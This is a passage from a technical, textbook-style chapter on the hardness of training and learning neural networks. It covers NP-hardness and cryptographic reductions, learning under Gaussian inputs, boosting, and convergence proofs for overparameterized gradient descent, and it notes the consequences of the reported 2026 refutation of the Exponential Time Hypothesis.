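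The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, so the lower bound no longer has any support, although it may still be true. The same applies to the bound for a single ReLU in the previous section. Goel and colleagues also proved lower bounds for two or more ReLUs under the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that is also false because it implies the ordinary hypothesis.

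The W[1]-hardness proof is a reduction and remains valid. The claim that Clique has no fixed-parameter algorithm used to follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It is now a separate conjecture with one fewer argument in its favour.

| Conclusion about training | Assumption | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time finder for two or more hidden ReLUs, or for two inputs and a growing number of hidden units | P ≠ NP | Open |
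| No efficient proper learner for the threshold networks above | RP ≠ NP | Open |
| No fixed-parameter algorithm in $n$ for four ReLUs | Clique has no fixed-parameter algorithm | Open, no longer implied by the Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| Exact fitting with two outputs is not in NP | ∃ℝ ≠ NP | Open |
| Training deep networks with polynomial activations and weights of limited length is not in NP | The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse to its second level | Open |
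| The exponent of $m$ must grow in proportion to $n$ | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted |

The new 3-SAT algorithms have no immediate practical use for training. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The input must have $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses for the version that attains the stated running time, and $2^{10^{10}}$ variables for the simpler version in the main text. The observable universe contains about $2^{266}$ atoms, so on any formula that a computer could store, OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment.

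Szeider also checked the formal statement in Lean and found that it expresses the intended result, with a weaker but still subexponential bound. The size calculation doesn't cover Anthropic's separate algorithm, whose core an internal model found on October 16 without human input. The refutation removes the proof that much faster training algorithms are impossible, but it doesn't provide such an algorithm.

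### What follows for proper learning

As shown earlier, an efficient proper learner would yield an efficient randomized consistent-hypothesis finder. Since finding consistent weights for the threshold networks above is NP-hard, these networks have no efficient proper learner unless RP = NP. This holds even in the realizable setting, whereas a single perceptron was hard to learn only in the agnostic setting.

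The same argument works for ReLU networks if any output that differs from the label counts as a mistake. For networks with two inputs, we have to measure efficiency in terms of the number of hidden units, because the number of inputs is fixed. If the number of hidden units is also fixed, the algorithm of Arora and colleagues finds an exact fit in polynomial time.

All these proofs tightly restrict the number of hidden units. In the example with levees, 32 ReLUs have to fit 279 examples, and 31 could not fit them exactly. A network with at least as many hidden ReLUs as examples can fit any sample without contradictory labels, and a randomized algorithm by Boob and colleagues finds suitable weights in polynomial time. Such wide networks form a different class, with its own sample complexity.

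Limiting the size of the output weights instead of the number of hidden units can also make proper learning feasible. Anthony and Bartlett consider networks with a linear output unit whose weights' absolute values sum to at most $B$. These networks can have any number of hidden threshold units, but each may use only a fixed number of inputs. Their algorithm, Construct, adds one hidden unit at a time. At step $i$ it multiplies the current network's output by $1 - 2/(i+1)$ and gives the remaining share of the weight to a new unit, which it chooses to make the squared error nearly as small as possible.

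After $r$ steps, the average squared error on the sample is within $8B^2/r$ of the best that any network in the class can achieve. With $B = 1$, 160 hidden units bring it within 0.05. To find each new unit, Construct can use Splitting, the procedure from the previous section that lists all labellings of a unit with few inputs. Construct never has to decide whether some small number of units is enough, the problem that encodes graph colouring. It must still find a nearly optimal unit at every step, so it is not known to be efficient when the units can use all the inputs.

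The hardness proofs also rely on distributions concentrated on constructed examples. Anthony and Bartlett report that Eric Baum found an efficient algorithm that does nearly as well as the best network with two hidden threshold units when the input distribution is spherically symmetric, although the function it returns may not be such a network. For ReLU networks, Sitan Chen, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka gave a fixed-parameter learning algorithm that works under several assumptions, including normally distributed inputs and a limit on how steeply the network's output can change.

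A learner can also avoid the hard samples by choosing some inputs itself and asking an expert for their labels. Baum found efficient algorithms of this kind for threshold networks with up to four hidden units. Such a learner can locate the hidden units' planes directly by choosing inputs near the point where a label changes. A fixed sample may not contain this information.

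## Learners allowed to output something other than a network in the class

The hardness results for networks with hidden units apply to learners that must return a network of the prescribed size. Someone who only wants good predictions doesn't need this restriction, and allowing other outputs can make a hard learning problem easy.

### Three-term formulas

A 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula is an OR of three ANDs, such as "($a$ and $b$) or $c$ or ($d$ and not $e$)". We can adapt the earlier graph-colouring proof to show that these formulas are hard to fit. Each vertex again has its own input, but now the vertex examples have label 1, the edge examples have label 0, and we leave out the example with all inputs 0.

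If the graph can be coloured with three colours, then a 3-term DNF formula fits the sample. Each term stands for a colour and requires the inputs of all vertices of other colours to be 0. Each vertex example then satisfies the term for its own colour, and no edge example satisfies any term. Conversely, if a 3-term DNF formula fits the sample, each vertex can be coloured according to a term that its example satisfies. If both ends of an edge had the same colour, their examples would satisfy the same term. That term could not require any input to be 1, because no input is 1 in both examples, and it could not require either end's input to be 0. The edge's example would therefore satisfy the term too, but that example has label 0, so the two ends must have different colours. So unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm learns these formulas properly, as Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988.

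Suppose the learner may return a 3-CNF formula, which is an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most three literals (a literal is a variable or its negation). Multiplying out the brackets turns any 3-term DNF formula into a 3-CNF formula with one clause for each way of picking one literal from every term.

If one of the terms is true, all its literals are true, so every clause contains a true literal. If all three terms are false, we can pick a false literal from each, and these literals form a false clause. The example above becomes "($a$ or $c$ or $d$) and ($a$ or $c$ or not $e$) and ($b$ or $c$ or $d$) and ($b$ or $c$ or not $e$)".

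Fitting a 3-CNF formula is easy. The learner starts with the AND of all possible clauses and, for each example with label 1, deletes every clause that is false on it. It never deletes a clause of the target formula, because those clauses are true on every example with label 1. Each example with label 0 makes at least one target clause false, so the final formula fits the whole sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the same procedure in terms of the negated formula.

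The larger class needs more examples. With ten inputs there are 1,350 possible clauses, and so at most $2^{1350}$ formulas. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the counting bound for the realizable setting is about 18,800 examples. For 3-term DNF formulas it is only about 750, because there are only about $3^{30}$ of them (each term can contain an input, its negation or neither). In general, the bound for the larger class grows like $n^3$ instead of $n$, so it is still polynomial.

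The learner has not solved the colouring problem, because for any graph, the formula with the clause "not $i$ or not $j$" for each edge $i$–$j$ fits the sample above, whether or not three colours are enough. The same is true of networks. In the colouring proof for $k$ hidden threshold units and an AND output, the examples for single vertices have label 0 and all the others have label 1. A network with two hidden units and an OR output can fit every such sample by outputting 0 if exactly one input is 1, and 1 otherwise. Anthony and Bartlett note that their hardness theorems do not rule out an efficient algorithm that competes with the best small network but returns something else.

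Reductions from NP-hard problems are unlikely to prove that improper learning is hard. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if a reduction that fixes all its queries to the learner in advance proved that learning general Boolean circuits is NP-hard (cited in Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026, *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*). Hardness results for improper learning therefore usually start from problems that seem hard on random instances.

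### A learner as a test for randomness

A pseudorandom function family contains one function for each secret key. Anyone with the key can evaluate the function quickly, but without it, no polynomial-time algorithm that sees examples can distinguish a function with a random key from one whose outputs are independent coin flips.

Suppose small networks can compute every function in such a family, and these networks have an efficient learner, proper or improper. We receive labelled examples with random inputs and want to know whether the labels come from a keyed function in the family or from coin flips. We run the learner with $\varepsilon = 1/4$ and $\delta = 0.01$, then test its predictor on 400 fresh examples.

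If the labels come from a keyed function, some network fits them perfectly, so with probability at least 0.99 the predictor has error below 1/4. We then expect more than 300 of the 400 predictions to be correct. If the labels are coin flips, we expect only 200, because the training data contain no information about the label of a new input, and inputs of 100 bits or so almost never repeat. A test that answers "keyed function" when at least 250 predictions are correct is therefore wrong with probability about 0.01. An efficient learner would make this test efficient, which would contradict the assumption that the family is pseudorandom.

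This argument requires only accurate predictions on new inputs, so the form of the predictor doesn't matter, whereas the earlier argument for proper learners required a member of $H$ that fit perfectly.

With 100-bit keys there are at most $2^{100}$ functions, so by the counting bound about 300 examples are enough at these values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Trying every key on these examples would find a good function, but it would take up to $2^{100}$ attempts.

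### Decryption as the target function

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant applied this idea to public-key encryption in 1989. An RSA public key consists of an exponent $e$ and a number $N$ that is the product of two large primes. The ciphertext of a message $u$ is $c = u^e \bmod N$, the remainder when $u^e$ is divided by $N$. The private key is another exponent $s$, for which $c^s \bmod N = u$. With the toy values $N = 33$, $e = 3$ and $s = 7$, the message 5 becomes 26, and $26^7 \bmod 33$ is 5 again.

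Anyone can produce labelled examples for the decryption function without the private key by encrypting random messages and using each ciphertext as an input and the last bit of its message as the label. A learner that did slightly better than chance on fresh ciphertexts would let an attacker predict the last bits of secret messages, and a known method turns such predictions into full decryption.

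Raising $c$ to the power $s$ takes many multiplications in sequence, which seems to require a deep network. Kearns and Valiant avoid this by adding $c^2$, $c^4$, $c^8$ and so on, all modulo $N$, to the input, which an attacker could compute anyway. Decryption then only has to multiply, modulo $N$, the powers that correspond to the 1s in the binary expansion of $s$. In the toy example these are 26, 16 and 25, whose product is 10,400, or 5 modulo 33. A threshold network of polynomial size with a fixed number of layers can do this. If RSA is hard to break, no efficient algorithm can learn such networks, even improperly. No efficient way to break RSA on an ordinary computer is known, though a large quantum computer would break it.

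Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov reduced the depth to a single hidden layer in 2006, using encryption schemes by Oded Regev. In one of these schemes, the key's owner decrypts by computing a weighted sum $t$ of the ciphertext's bits, with secret weights, and checking whether $t$ modulo $q$ is closer to 0 or to $q/2$. As $t$ increases, the decrypted bit, which is the label, alternates between 0 and 1, so a single threshold can't compute it. But the condition $(t-a)(t-b) > 0$ excludes exactly the values from $a$ to $b$, so an AND of such conditions, one for each stretch with label 0, leaves the stretches with label 1. Each condition becomes a threshold unit if we multiply it out and treat every product of two input bits as an extra input.

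Decryption is therefore an intersection of halfspaces, a function that outputs 1 when several threshold units all output 1. Padding the inputs with unused bits makes the number of units small compared with $n$. This lets Klivans and Sherstov prove hardness for networks with $n^c$ hidden threshold units and an AND output, for any constant $c > 0$. The result does not cover a fixed number of units, such as the five in the running example.

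A lattice consists of all sums of whole-number multiples of some given vectors. The security of Regev's schemes depends on the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector to within a factor polynomial in the dimension. Some of the results assume that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm can do this either.

### Hard networks with Gaussian inputs

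The inputs in the proofs above are ciphertexts, which look nothing like ordinary data. So researchers later studied whether networks are easier to learn when the $n$ inputs are independent standard normal numbers, called Gaussian inputs.

A Boolean function $f$ that is hard to learn on random bits does not immediately give a ReLU network that is hard to learn on standard normal inputs. The network could convert each input to a random bit by taking its sign, then compute $f$. But a ReLU network is continuous, so it can only approximate the sign's jump at zero with a steep ramp. When an input lies on the ramp, the network's output depends on how it extends $f$ to non-Boolean inputs, and an attacker with only Boolean examples doesn't know those values.

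Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi solved this problem in 2021. They add a function $\mathrm{bad}(z)$ that is at least 1 when any input lies on the ramp and falls to 0 a short distance away. If $f$ takes values between 0 and 1, the network

$$\big[f(\mathrm{ramp}(z)) - \mathrm{bad}(z)\big]_+ = \big[f(\mathrm{sign}(z)) - \mathrm{bad}(z)\big]_+$$

outputs 0 wherever the ramp and the true sign differ. To turn a Boolean example $(x, y)$ into a Gaussian one, the attacker draws random magnitudes, gives them the signs that $x$ specifies, and sets the label to $[y - \mathrm{bad}(z)]_+$. These labels are exactly right, so even a learner that tolerates no noise must succeed on them. If the ramp and its margins have total width $1/n^2$, some input falls there with probability at most $0.4/n$. The labels of nearly all examples therefore still reveal $f$.

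This construction adds two hidden layers, and Daniely and Vardi used it to prove hardness for networks with three hidden layers. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved hardness for two in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. Their hard function comes from the Learning with Rounding problem, in which $w$ is a secret list of whole numbers, each input $x$ is a random list of whole numbers below $q$, and the label is $w \cdot x \bmod q$, rounded to one of a few levels. With $q = 16$, two levels, $w = (3,5)$ and $x = (4,9)$, the sum is 57, which is 9 modulo 16. This is in the upper half of the range, so the label is 1. They assume that no fast algorithm can tell such labels from random ones. Several proposals for practical encryption rely on related assumptions.

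The weighted sum takes only polynomially many values, so the second hidden layer can check for each value separately. The same layer must also output 0 if any input is on the ramp. For two inputs, with $s_1$ and $s_2$ equal to 1 when the corresponding input is bad, Chen and colleagues start from an expression of the form

$$\psi(s_1,s_2) - \psi(1,s_2) - \psi(s_1,1) + \psi(1,1),$$

which is 0 whenever $s_1$ or $s_2$ is 1. With $n$ inputs this would have $2^n$ terms, so they use a shortened version with quasipolynomially many, meaning that the exponent of $n$ grows like a power of $\log n$. An efficient learner for two hidden layers of ReLUs would therefore give a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for Learning with Rounding. No such algorithm is known.

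For networks with one hidden layer, the known hardness result requires a little noise in the labels. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) starts from a problem with a secret unit vector $w$. Each example consists of a Gaussian input $x$ and the fractional part of $\gamma\, w \cdot x + e$, where $e$ is a small error and $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt n$. A fast algorithm for telling these fractional parts from random numbers would give a fast quantum algorithm for the lattice problem above.

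A zigzag function of $\gamma\, w \cdot x$ with period 1 depends only on the fractional part of $\gamma\, w \cdot x$, so the attacker can compute its labels without knowing $w$. A network with one hidden layer can compute this zigzag exactly over any bounded range, using about one ReLU per bend. For 100 inputs, $\gamma = 20$ and $w \cdot x$ almost always lies between −5 and 5, so the zigzag repeats 200 times over that range and has about 400 bends. In general, slightly more than $\sqrt{n\log n}$ hidden units are enough for $n$ inputs. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient learner for such networks can do noticeably better than always predicting the average label.

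The noise can be smaller than any fixed power of $1/n$, but not exponentially small. Li and colleagues point out that the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász lattice algorithm, from 1982, can learn a similar function, a cosine of $w \cdot x$, when the labels are almost exact. A method this sensitive to error would have little practical value.

### Random constraints and local generators

In 2014 Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proposed a different starting point, the problem of refuting random $K$-SAT formulas. Such a formula consists of randomly chosen clauses with $K$ variables each, and with enough clauses it almost certainly has no satisfying assignment. A refutation algorithm must recognize most of these formulas as unsatisfiable without ever rejecting a satisfiable one.

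To use this for learning, we treat constraints as examples and the unknown assignment as the weights of the target function. If an assignment satisfies the formula, some function in the class labels all the examples correctly. If the formula is random, the labels are, after some preparation, as unpredictable as coin flips. Training a learner on some of the constraints and testing it on the rest therefore distinguishes the two cases, as in the test for pseudorandom functions.

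The hardness assumption in the 2014 paper covered a broad family of constraints, and Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer refuted it in 2015. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz then based their results on $K$-SAT alone. They assume, roughly, that for every power $c$ there is a $K$ for which no polynomial-time algorithm refutes random $K$-SAT formulas with $n^c$ clauses. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm learns DNF formulas with polynomially many terms, or intersections of $k$ halfspaces where $k$ grows faster than $\log n$.

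Daniely and Vardi's results use local pseudorandom generators. These stretch a random seed of $n$ bits into $n^c$ bits, applying a fixed rule to $K$ seed bits in publicly known positions to compute each output bit. For example, with $K = 5$, the rule could be $x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_3 \oplus (x_4 \land x_5)$. Daniely and Vardi assume that for every $c$ there are a $K$ and a rule for which no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the output from random bits.

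The generator becomes a learning problem if each input consists of $K$ blocks of $n$ bits, each containing a single 1 that marks a position in the seed. The label is the generator's output bit for the marked positions. In the example with $K = 5$, 16 of the 32 patterns of seed bits give an output of 1. A separate threshold unit can check for each of these 16 patterns, with weights that depend on the secret seed. A network with $5n$ inputs, 16 hidden units and an OR output therefore computes the label.

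This argument doesn't rule out a learner that needs more than $n^c$ examples, because the generator doesn't produce enough output to supply them. For the rule in the example, polynomial-time attacks exist at about $n^{1.5}$ output bits. A larger $c$ requires a larger $K$, and so more hidden units. Daniely and Vardi therefore prove hardness for networks whose number of hidden units grows with $n$, however slowly, but not for any fixed number.

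The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis don't contradict either assumption, because they don't run in polynomial time. Both ideas are still in use. In *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*, Li, Ren and Zhong (2026) rely on a stronger version of the random $K$-SAT assumption and also study generators whose output bits each depend on only a few seed bits.

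| Assumption | Networks with no efficient learner, even an improper one | Inputs in the proof | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA is hard to break | Threshold networks with a fixed number of layers | Ciphertexts | Open for ordinary computers |
| Lattice problem is hard | $n^c$ hidden threshold units with an AND output | Ciphertexts | Open |
| Lattice problem is hard for quantum computers | One hidden layer of ReLUs, slightly noisy labels | Gaussian | Open |
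| Learning with Rounding takes more than quasipolynomial time | Two hidden layers of ReLUs, exact labels | Gaussian | Open |
| Random $K$-SAT is hard to refute | Intersections of halfspaces, if their number grows faster than $\log n$ | Encoded constraints | Open |
| Local pseudorandom generators exist for every $c$ | Any growing number of hidden ReLUs | Encoded positions | Open |

### Monotone circuits after the refutation

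In July 2026, Cavalar and colleagues studied a case between proper and improper learning. A monotone circuit uses only ANDs and ORs, so it is a threshold network without negative weights, and a monotone formula is a monotone circuit that uses each unit's output only once. The learner has to compete with monotone formulas of size $n$ on $n$ inputs, and it may return a monotone circuit of size up to $n^{(\log n)^{1-\alpha}}$, for any fixed $\alpha > 0$. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis for randomized algorithms, they prove that the learner needs time $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$, which grows faster than any polynomial.

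The reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with $v$ variables into a learning problem of size $N \approx 2^{\sqrt v}$. If the 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, a small monotone formula labels every example correctly. If it is not, no monotone circuit of the permitted size does noticeably better than chance. An efficient learner would therefore tell the two cases apart. Since $v$ is about $(\log N)^2$, a lower bound of $2^{\Omega(v)}$ for 3-SAT becomes $N^{\Omega(\log N)}$ for learning.

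The 3-SAT algorithm from Anthropic is deterministic, so it also refutes the randomized hypothesis, and the exact bound is no longer supported. The reduction is still valid. A time polynomial in $N$ corresponds to roughly $2^{\sqrt v}$ for 3-SAT, up to a constant in the exponent, and the new algorithms are much slower than that. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new algorithms' running time as $2^{O(v\log\log v/\sqrt{\log v})}$.

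Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the refuted hypothesis with an older, weaker one that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. They show that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{v^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. Under the randomized version of this hypothesis, the reduction implies that learning takes more than about $N^{(\log N)^{1-2\varepsilon}}$ steps, which still exceeds any polynomial when $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The conclusion that no efficient learner exists therefore holds under an assumption that is still open, but it does not apply to learners that return a network with negative weights.

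### Algorithms for Gaussian inputs

The hardness proofs for Gaussian inputs use networks whose size grows as a power of $n$. Small networks are easier to learn. If the first layer has $k$ units, the output depends on the input only through $k$ weighted sums, so at most $k$ directions in the input space matter.

The 2020 algorithm by Sitan Chen, Klivans and Meka finds the relevant directions by filtering the examples. If the label is $[x_1]_+$, for example, about 16% of the examples have labels above 1. Among these, the average of $x_1^2$ is about 2.5, while the average square of every other input is still 1. In general, the algorithm looks for a direction in which filtering changes the average square, then repeats the search among the remaining directions. Once it has found all the relevant directions, it can try all small networks on a fine grid of weights, in time that doesn't depend on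 $n$.

The running time is a polynomial in $n$ times a function of the network's size and the target error $\varepsilon$. The algorithm works at any depth, but requires units without thresholds. For one hidden layer of $k$ units, Chen and colleagues give its running time as $k^{\mathrm{poly}(k/\varepsilon)}$ times a polynomial in $n$, which is exponential in both $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$. If all the output weights are positive, an algorithm by Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane runs in time $(k/\varepsilon)^{\log^2 k}$ times a polynomial in $n/\varepsilon$. In 2023 Diakonikolas and Kane gave an algorithm for output weights of either sign that runs in time $(nk/\varepsilon)^{O(k)}$, which is polynomial in both $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$ for fixed $k$.

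It also helps if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels. Such a learner can learn networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs in time polynomial in all the parameters when the inputs are Gaussian. But Chen and colleagues prove that, above some fixed depth, no efficient learner exists for ReLU networks even with these queries, if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds. One assumption is that Learning with Errors, the lattice-based problem behind one of Regev's encryption schemes, is hard.

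### Votes of units with few inputs

Limiting the output weights and the number of inputs to each hidden unit makes learning possible for every input distribution. Anthony and Bartlett consider networks whose output $f(x)$ is a weighted average of hidden threshold units, with label 1 if $f(x)$ is above one half. They assume $f(x)$ is always at least some margin $\gamma$ away from one half on the correct side. A majority vote of five units has margin 0.1, because at least three of the five must agree with the label.

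For any weighting of the sample, at least one hidden unit then has weighted error at most $1/2 - \gamma$. Suppose we pick a unit at random, with probability equal to its output weight. On an example with label 1, the unit is wrong with probability $1 - f(x)$, which is at most $1/2 - \gamma$, and the same bound holds for label 0. The average weighted error over the units is therefore at most $1/2 - \gamma$, so at least one unit meets this bound.

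If each unit has at most a fixed number of inputs, the Splitting procedure can list every possible labelling and find the unit with the least weighted error. AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm by Freund and Schapire, repeats this search, each time raising the weights of the examples the last unit mislabelled relative to the others. If that unit's weighted error is 0.4, for instance, the relative weights rise by a factor of 1.5. More accurate units get more weight in the final vote.

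After $T$ rounds, the vote mislabels at most a fraction $e^{-2\gamma^2T}$ of the sample. With 1,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.1$, this bound is below $1/1000$ after 346 rounds, so the vote fits the whole sample. The learner may return 346 hidden units when five would be enough, but it never has to search for the best combination of five. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, so the class of possible outputs stays small enough for the predictor to work on new data. *Learning of depth two neural nets with constant fan-in*, by Auer, Kwek and colleagues, also gives algorithms for networks of this kind that may return many more hidden units than the target has.

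When the labels are real numbers, the Construct algorithm from the previous section can be used instead, and we can show why it works with a similar averaging argument. Suppose we choose the new unit at random according to the output weights of the best network in the class, and give it a share $\alpha$ of the total weight. Let $e_i$ be the amount by which the squared error after step $i$ exceeds that of the best network. On average, the excess after step $i$ is at most $(1-\alpha)e_{i-1} + \alpha^2B^2$, so some unit does at least this well. With $\alpha = 2/(i+1)$, induction gives $e_i \leq 4B^2/i$. The earlier bound of $8B^2/r$ after $r$ steps is twice as large because the steps there need only be approximately optimal.

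If the units can use all the inputs, each round of either algorithm requires agnostic learning of a perceptron. Using an improper learner for this step probably doesn't help. Suppose the target is an intersection of $k$ halfspaces and both labels are equally common. Every unit outputs 1 on the examples with label 1, and at least one of the $k$ units outputs 0 on each example with label 0. Some unit therefore has error at most $1/2 - 1/(2k)$, which is 0.45 for ten units. An efficient agnostic learner for perceptrons, even an improper one, could come close to this error, and boosting would then learn the intersection efficiently. Klivans and Sherstov showed that, under the lattice assumption, no algorithm can do this when $k$ grows as a power of $n$.

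## Gradient descent on large networks as a finder

The hardness results for fitting ReLU networks don't apply once there are at least as many hidden ReLUs as examples. We can then directly write down a consistent hypothesis for any sample without contradictory labels.

### Fitting any labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, give a short construction. Suppose first that the inputs are numbers $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_m$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_m$. We use one hidden ReLU per example and place its bend $b_j$ just to the left of $x_j$, so that the network computes

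$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m w_j\,[x - b_j]_+ .$$

The $j$-th unit outputs 0 on every input to the left of $b_j$, so only the first $i$ units are active on $x_i$. The first label therefore determines $w_1$, the second determines $w_2$, and so on. Each step always has a solution because its one new unknown has a positive coefficient.

For example, let the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 have labels 1, 0, 1 and 1, with bends at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first example requires $w_1 = 1$. The second requires $2w_1 + w_2 = 0$, so $w_2 = -2$. The third requires $3w_1 + 2w_2 + w_3 = 1$, so $w_3 = 2$, and the fourth gives $w_4 = -1$ in the same way.

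If each input is a list of $n$ numbers, we choose a direction $a$ for which the values $a \cdot x_i$ are all different, and apply the construction to those values. Almost any random direction works. The network needs only $n + 2m$ adjustable numbers, because all the hidden units share the direction $a$. For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, the network needs 102,352.

This method efficiently finds a consistent hypothesis, but we would not expect that hypothesis to predict anything, since it depends on the input only through its projection onto an arbitrary direction. The VC dimension shows that other methods can fail too. Networks with $k$ hidden ReLUs can fit any labels on $k$ distinct inputs, so their VC dimension is at least $k$. With five hidden units per example, the sample is smaller than the earlier lower bound requires at $\varepsilon = 1/8$ and $\delta = 1/100$. Every learning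 algorithm, including gradient descent, therefore fails on some distribution that a network in the class fits perfectly.

### Why gradient descent reaches zero training error

In practice, people train networks by gradient descent. It starts from random weights and repeatedly changes each one slightly, in proportion to how fast the training loss falls as that weight changes. The loss of a network with hidden units is not convex, so gradient descent could in principle stop at weights that fit the data badly but can't be improved by any small change.

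Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that this does not happen if the network is wide enough. Their network has $k$ hidden ReLUs and computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{r=1}^k a_r\,[w_r \cdot x]_+ .$$

Each $a_r$ is set to 1 or −1 at random and stays fixed, while the entries of each $w_r$ are initially drawn from a standard normal distribution. All inputs have length 1, and the loss is the squared error.

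Instead of following the weights, the proof follows the network's outputs $u_1, \dots, u_m$ on the training examples. If the steps are infinitely small, then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^m G_{ij}\,(y_j - u_j),$$

where $G_{ij}$ is $x_i \cdot x_j$ times the fraction of hidden units that are active on both $x_i$ and $x_j$. If $G$ stayed constant, this would be a linear equation, and the errors $y_j - u_j$ would shrink exponentially at a rate of at least the smallest eigenvalue of $G$.

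This eigenvalue is small when two inputs are nearly parallel. In a very wide network, half of the units are active on each input. With just two inputs, at an angle of 60 degrees, a third of the units are active on both, so $G$ has $1/2$ on the diagonal and $1/6$ elsewhere, and its smallest eigenvalue is $1/3$. At an angle of 1 degree, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.003, so gradient descent takes over a hundred times as long to give the two inputs different labels. Du and colleagues show that in the limit of infinite width the smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_0$, is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

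$G$ does change during training, but only when a unit switches between active and inactive on some example. If no $w_r$ moves further than a small distance $R$, at most a fraction of about $0.8R$ of the units can switch on a given example, on average. In a wide network each $w_r$ moves very little, because the $k$ units share the work of changing the output. While the errors are shrinking exponentially, the total movement of $w_r$ is at most

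$$\frac{\sqrt m\,\lVert y - u(0)\rVert}{\sqrt k\,\lambda_0},$$

where $\lVert y - u(0)\rVert$ is the length of the list of initial errors. Fast convergence therefore limits the movement, and limited movement keeps the convergence fast. For the argument to close, $R$ has to be of order $\delta\lambda_0/m^2$, which requires

$$k \geq C\,\frac{m^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3}$$

for some constant $C$. The training error then goes to zero with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the initial weights. The result also holds for steps of a fixed size of order $\lambda_0/m^2$. With labels 0 and 1, every output is on the correct side of one half once the total squared error is below $1/4$, so a finite number of steps is enough to label the whole sample correctly.

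In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) extended this to networks with many layers and to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. They assume that any two inputs are at least some minimum distance apart. The required width and number of steps are polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of that distance. They show that near the random starting weights, the squared length of the gradient is at least proportional to the loss, so gradient descent can't get stuck there while the loss is positive. The main difficulty is showing that the examples' contributions to the gradient don't cancel out. Because the inputs are separated, the hidden layers respond differently to them, and the random weights then make cancellation very unlikely.

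These theorems make gradient descent an efficient randomized finder for very wide networks, with no assumption about where the labels come from.

### How wide the theorems need the network to be

The factor $m^6$ alone is $10^{18}$ hidden units for 1,000 examples and about $10^{28}$ for 50,000. According to *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019), Du and colleagues also overlooked that $\lambda_0$ changes with the number of examples, which affects the convergence rate.

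The first width conditions for deep networks were even more demanding. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, mention widths of order $m^{24}$ and prove a milder condition. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) lists a later requirement of $m^7$, and a result that requires only that the number of weights exceed the square of the number of examples, which means more than 2.5 billion weights for 50,000 examples. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) states a version in which the width grows as $1/\lambda_0^2$.

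Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are large and may not apply directly in practice. They did not try to make the polynomials smaller, and they attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of the ReLU's bend.

Experiments at much smaller widths are consistent with the mechanism. Du and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 random inputs with random labels. The wider networks converged faster, fewer of their units switched, and their weights moved less.

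The mechanism may still be the wrong explanation for networks of ordinary size. When the weights barely move, the network behaves almost like a linear model whose features are fixed by the random starting weights, and the neural tangent kernel describes this model. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that such theorems may explain convergence at large width without explaining feature learning, in which the hidden units adapt to the data. Allen-Zhu and colleagues report that practical training often leaves the region their proof covers, but in their image-classification runs the gradient still stayed large enough to keep reducing the loss.

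### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested how well ordinary networks fit labels unrelated to the images. They used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They kept the architecture, the optimizer and its settings the same as for the true labels. The table gives the accuracies without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

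| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

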